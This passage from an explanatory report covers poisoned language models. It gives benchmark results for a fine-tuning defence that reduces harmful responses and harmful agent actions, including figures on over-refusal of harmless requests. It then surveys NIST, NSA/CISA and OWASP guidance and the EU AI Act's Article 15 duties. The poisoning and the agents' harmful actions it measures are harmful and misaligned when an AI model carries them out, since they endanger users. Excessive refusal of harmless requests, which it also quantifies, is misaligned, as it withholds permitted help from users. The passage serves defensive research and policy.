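| Qwen2.5-3B | Answering questions | 3.0% | 92.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Answering questions | 0.0% | 61.5% | 1.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Answering questions | 0.0% | 82.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Using tools | 14.0% | 93.9% | 3.5% |
| Granite-4.2-8B | Using tools | 13.2% | 90.2% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Working from a screen | 23.3% | 80.3% | 14.2% |
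| Qwen3-VL-8B | Working from a screen | 8.3% | 64.5% | 0.0% |

The highest figures in the last column mostly reflect how Granite behaved before fine-tuning. Its remaining harmful actions all came from one benchmark, on which it had already acted harmfully 26% of the time. The defence removed the harmful behaviour that fine-tuning had added but left the model about as unsafe as it was when the user downloaded it. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, no score on ordinary tasks fell by more than 1.1 percentage points, and most rose slightly.

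A simpler defence is to mix examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data. On the question-answering version of Qwen3-4B, this also prevented harmful responses, but the model then refused 44% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 2% with Lee and colleagues' method. For agents, an older method called Lisa reduced Granite's harmful actions to 10.0%, slightly better than Lee and colleagues' method, but Granite scored only 62.5% on ordinary tasks with Lisa, compared with 75.9% with their method.

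Users can't tell in advance whether a model is poisoned, so the defence's effect on a clean model also matters. The researchers tested it on Qwen3-4B before poisoning it. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses from 0.5% to 9.5%, while with the defence the rate was zero. The defended model refused 9.6% of harmless requests, compared with 3.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, and scored about 2 points lower in mathematics. That trade-off seems reasonable for someone who doesn't know where a model came from.

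The protection also lasted through repeated training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, then medical questions, then programming, the poisoned Qwen3-4B responded harmfully to 73.0% of harmful requests without the defence and 1.5% with it.

The method is weaker when the downloaded model's own responses are unsafe. Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the responses their defence used as a reference. It rated all of those from the tool-using agent as safe, but only 78% of those from the agent that worked from a screen. When the researchers replaced half of the reference responses with harmful ones, the tool-using agent took harmful actions 9.7% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the screen-based agent. The researchers tested only small models, so it is unknown how well the defence would work on the larger open models that companies often use.

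### Official advice and legal duties

Most official texts on poisoning are advice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, also known as AI 100-2, in 2025. It defines the main types of attack, including data and model poisoning, and describes defences and their limits. The document is voluntary guidance that developers can use as a common vocabulary.

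*AI Data Security*, from May 2025, is also voluntary guidance but is more practical. The US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published it with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. They advise organisations to record where their data came from, check hashes when they store or move it, and authenticate changes with digital signatures. They also discuss the attacks that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated with expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots.

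OWASP, a non-profit group that works on software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. In the 2025 edition, supply chain weaknesses rank third and data and model poisoning ranks fourth. OWASP recommends getting models from verifiable sources, checking signatures and hashes, and keeping bills of materials, for which it suggests CycloneDX, a format it developed.

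Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law, but it covers only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pretrained components. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, its developers must also eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs.

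These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a new regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The part of the Act that contains Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Recruitment software is one of those uses. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards that will turn the law into specific procedures.

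Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market has the main responsibility, even if it built the system on somebody else's model. Uploading an open model to Hugging Face does not by itself create this duty. A company that fine-tunes such a model to screen job applicants will have to consider whether the model could be poisoned, which a valid signature from the model's publisher doesn't rule out.
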